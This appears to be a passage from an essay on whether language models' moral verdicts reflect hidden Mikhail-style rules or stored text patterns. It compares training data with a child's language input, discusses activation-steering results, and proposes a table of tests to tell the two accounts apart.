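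Sauter and Schirmer intervened on the same model. They measured how adding context to a dilemma changed the network's activity, averaged these changes, and then added the average to the activity on new dilemmas or subtracted it. The model responded more to context when they added the average and less when they subtracted it. This is better evidence about causes, but it isn't clear what the average represents. The researchers gave more weight to dilemmas in which context had pushed the model further towards breaking the rule, so the average may partly represent a tendency to choose the rule-breaking answer whatever the context.

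### What a model's success says about people

Language models show that a general-purpose network can learn much of the mapping from stories to verdicts without a programmer supplying moral rules. This counts against the view that only a system with built-in moral principles could learn it, but it doesn't show that children learn it the way these networks do.

Mikhail argues that the rules are innate because children hear too little to learn them. Language models have had far more to learn from. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common estimate, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, so the model had roughly 100,000 times as much language. Its text also included court judgments, advice columns and philosophers' explanations of double effect, which small children never encounter. Fine-tuning then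 added direct feedback on its answers.

A fairer test would be to train a network on the amount and kind of language that a four-year-old has heard, then ask it to judge simple cases of deliberate and accidental harm. If it judged them as four-year-olds do, the argument that children need innate moral rules would be much weaker. Failure would be harder to interpret, because children also learn by watching people and by being scolded when they hurt someone, and they may be better learners than the network.

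If people have a moral grammar, it produces the verdicts they write down. A network trained on enough of those verdicts could learn to imitate them, just as it could learn to add from a long list of a calculator's answers. Its success would then depend on the human grammar, so it couldn't be evidence that people lack one. But a network could also learn to imitate people who judged by learned reactions or by Baumard's logic of fairness, so the success of language models is compatible with most theories of how people judge.

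### Hidden rules or stored patterns

Experiments could still show whether a model has acquired something like Mikhail's rules or relies on patterns in familiar text. The table lists the results we would expect in each case.

| Test | If the model uses hidden rules | If it uses stored patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Put the loop cases in an unfamiliar setting, without phrases such as "as a means to" | The gap between means and side effects stays about the same | The gap shrinks as the story becomes less familiar |
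| Combine features in a new way, such as a victim who agrees to be used as a means | The verdict follows from how each feature works in other cases | The verdict depends on which familiar story the case resembles |
| Describe a harmless act in the vocabulary of a violent one | The vocabulary has little effect | The vocabulary pulls the verdict towards "forbidden" |
| Change the network's internal record of whether a harm is a means | The same change alters verdicts about trolleys, hospitals and offices | Each kind of story needs a different change |

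The last test would be the most informative because it alters a step between the story and the verdict. To pass, a model would need such a record, and changing it would have to affect the model's verdicts about means and side effects but not its other answers.

The existing results don't clearly favour either possibility. Kilov and colleagues found that several models did badly when irrelevant details surrounded the important ones, which suggests that they relied on stored patterns. But Zhang's ten models combined acts in a regular way, which suggests something more general. A model could also use rules for some cases and resemblance for others, and newer models may differ from those already studied.

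Even if a model has hidden rules, they might differ from people's. To test for strong equivalence, researchers could use Pylyshyn's idea of relative complexity. They could write a series of cases whose act trees need more and more steps, then measure how long people take and how often models make mistakes. If the same cases were hard for both, and length and unusual wording didn't explain the shared difficulty, that would be evidence that models and people process the cases in similar ways.
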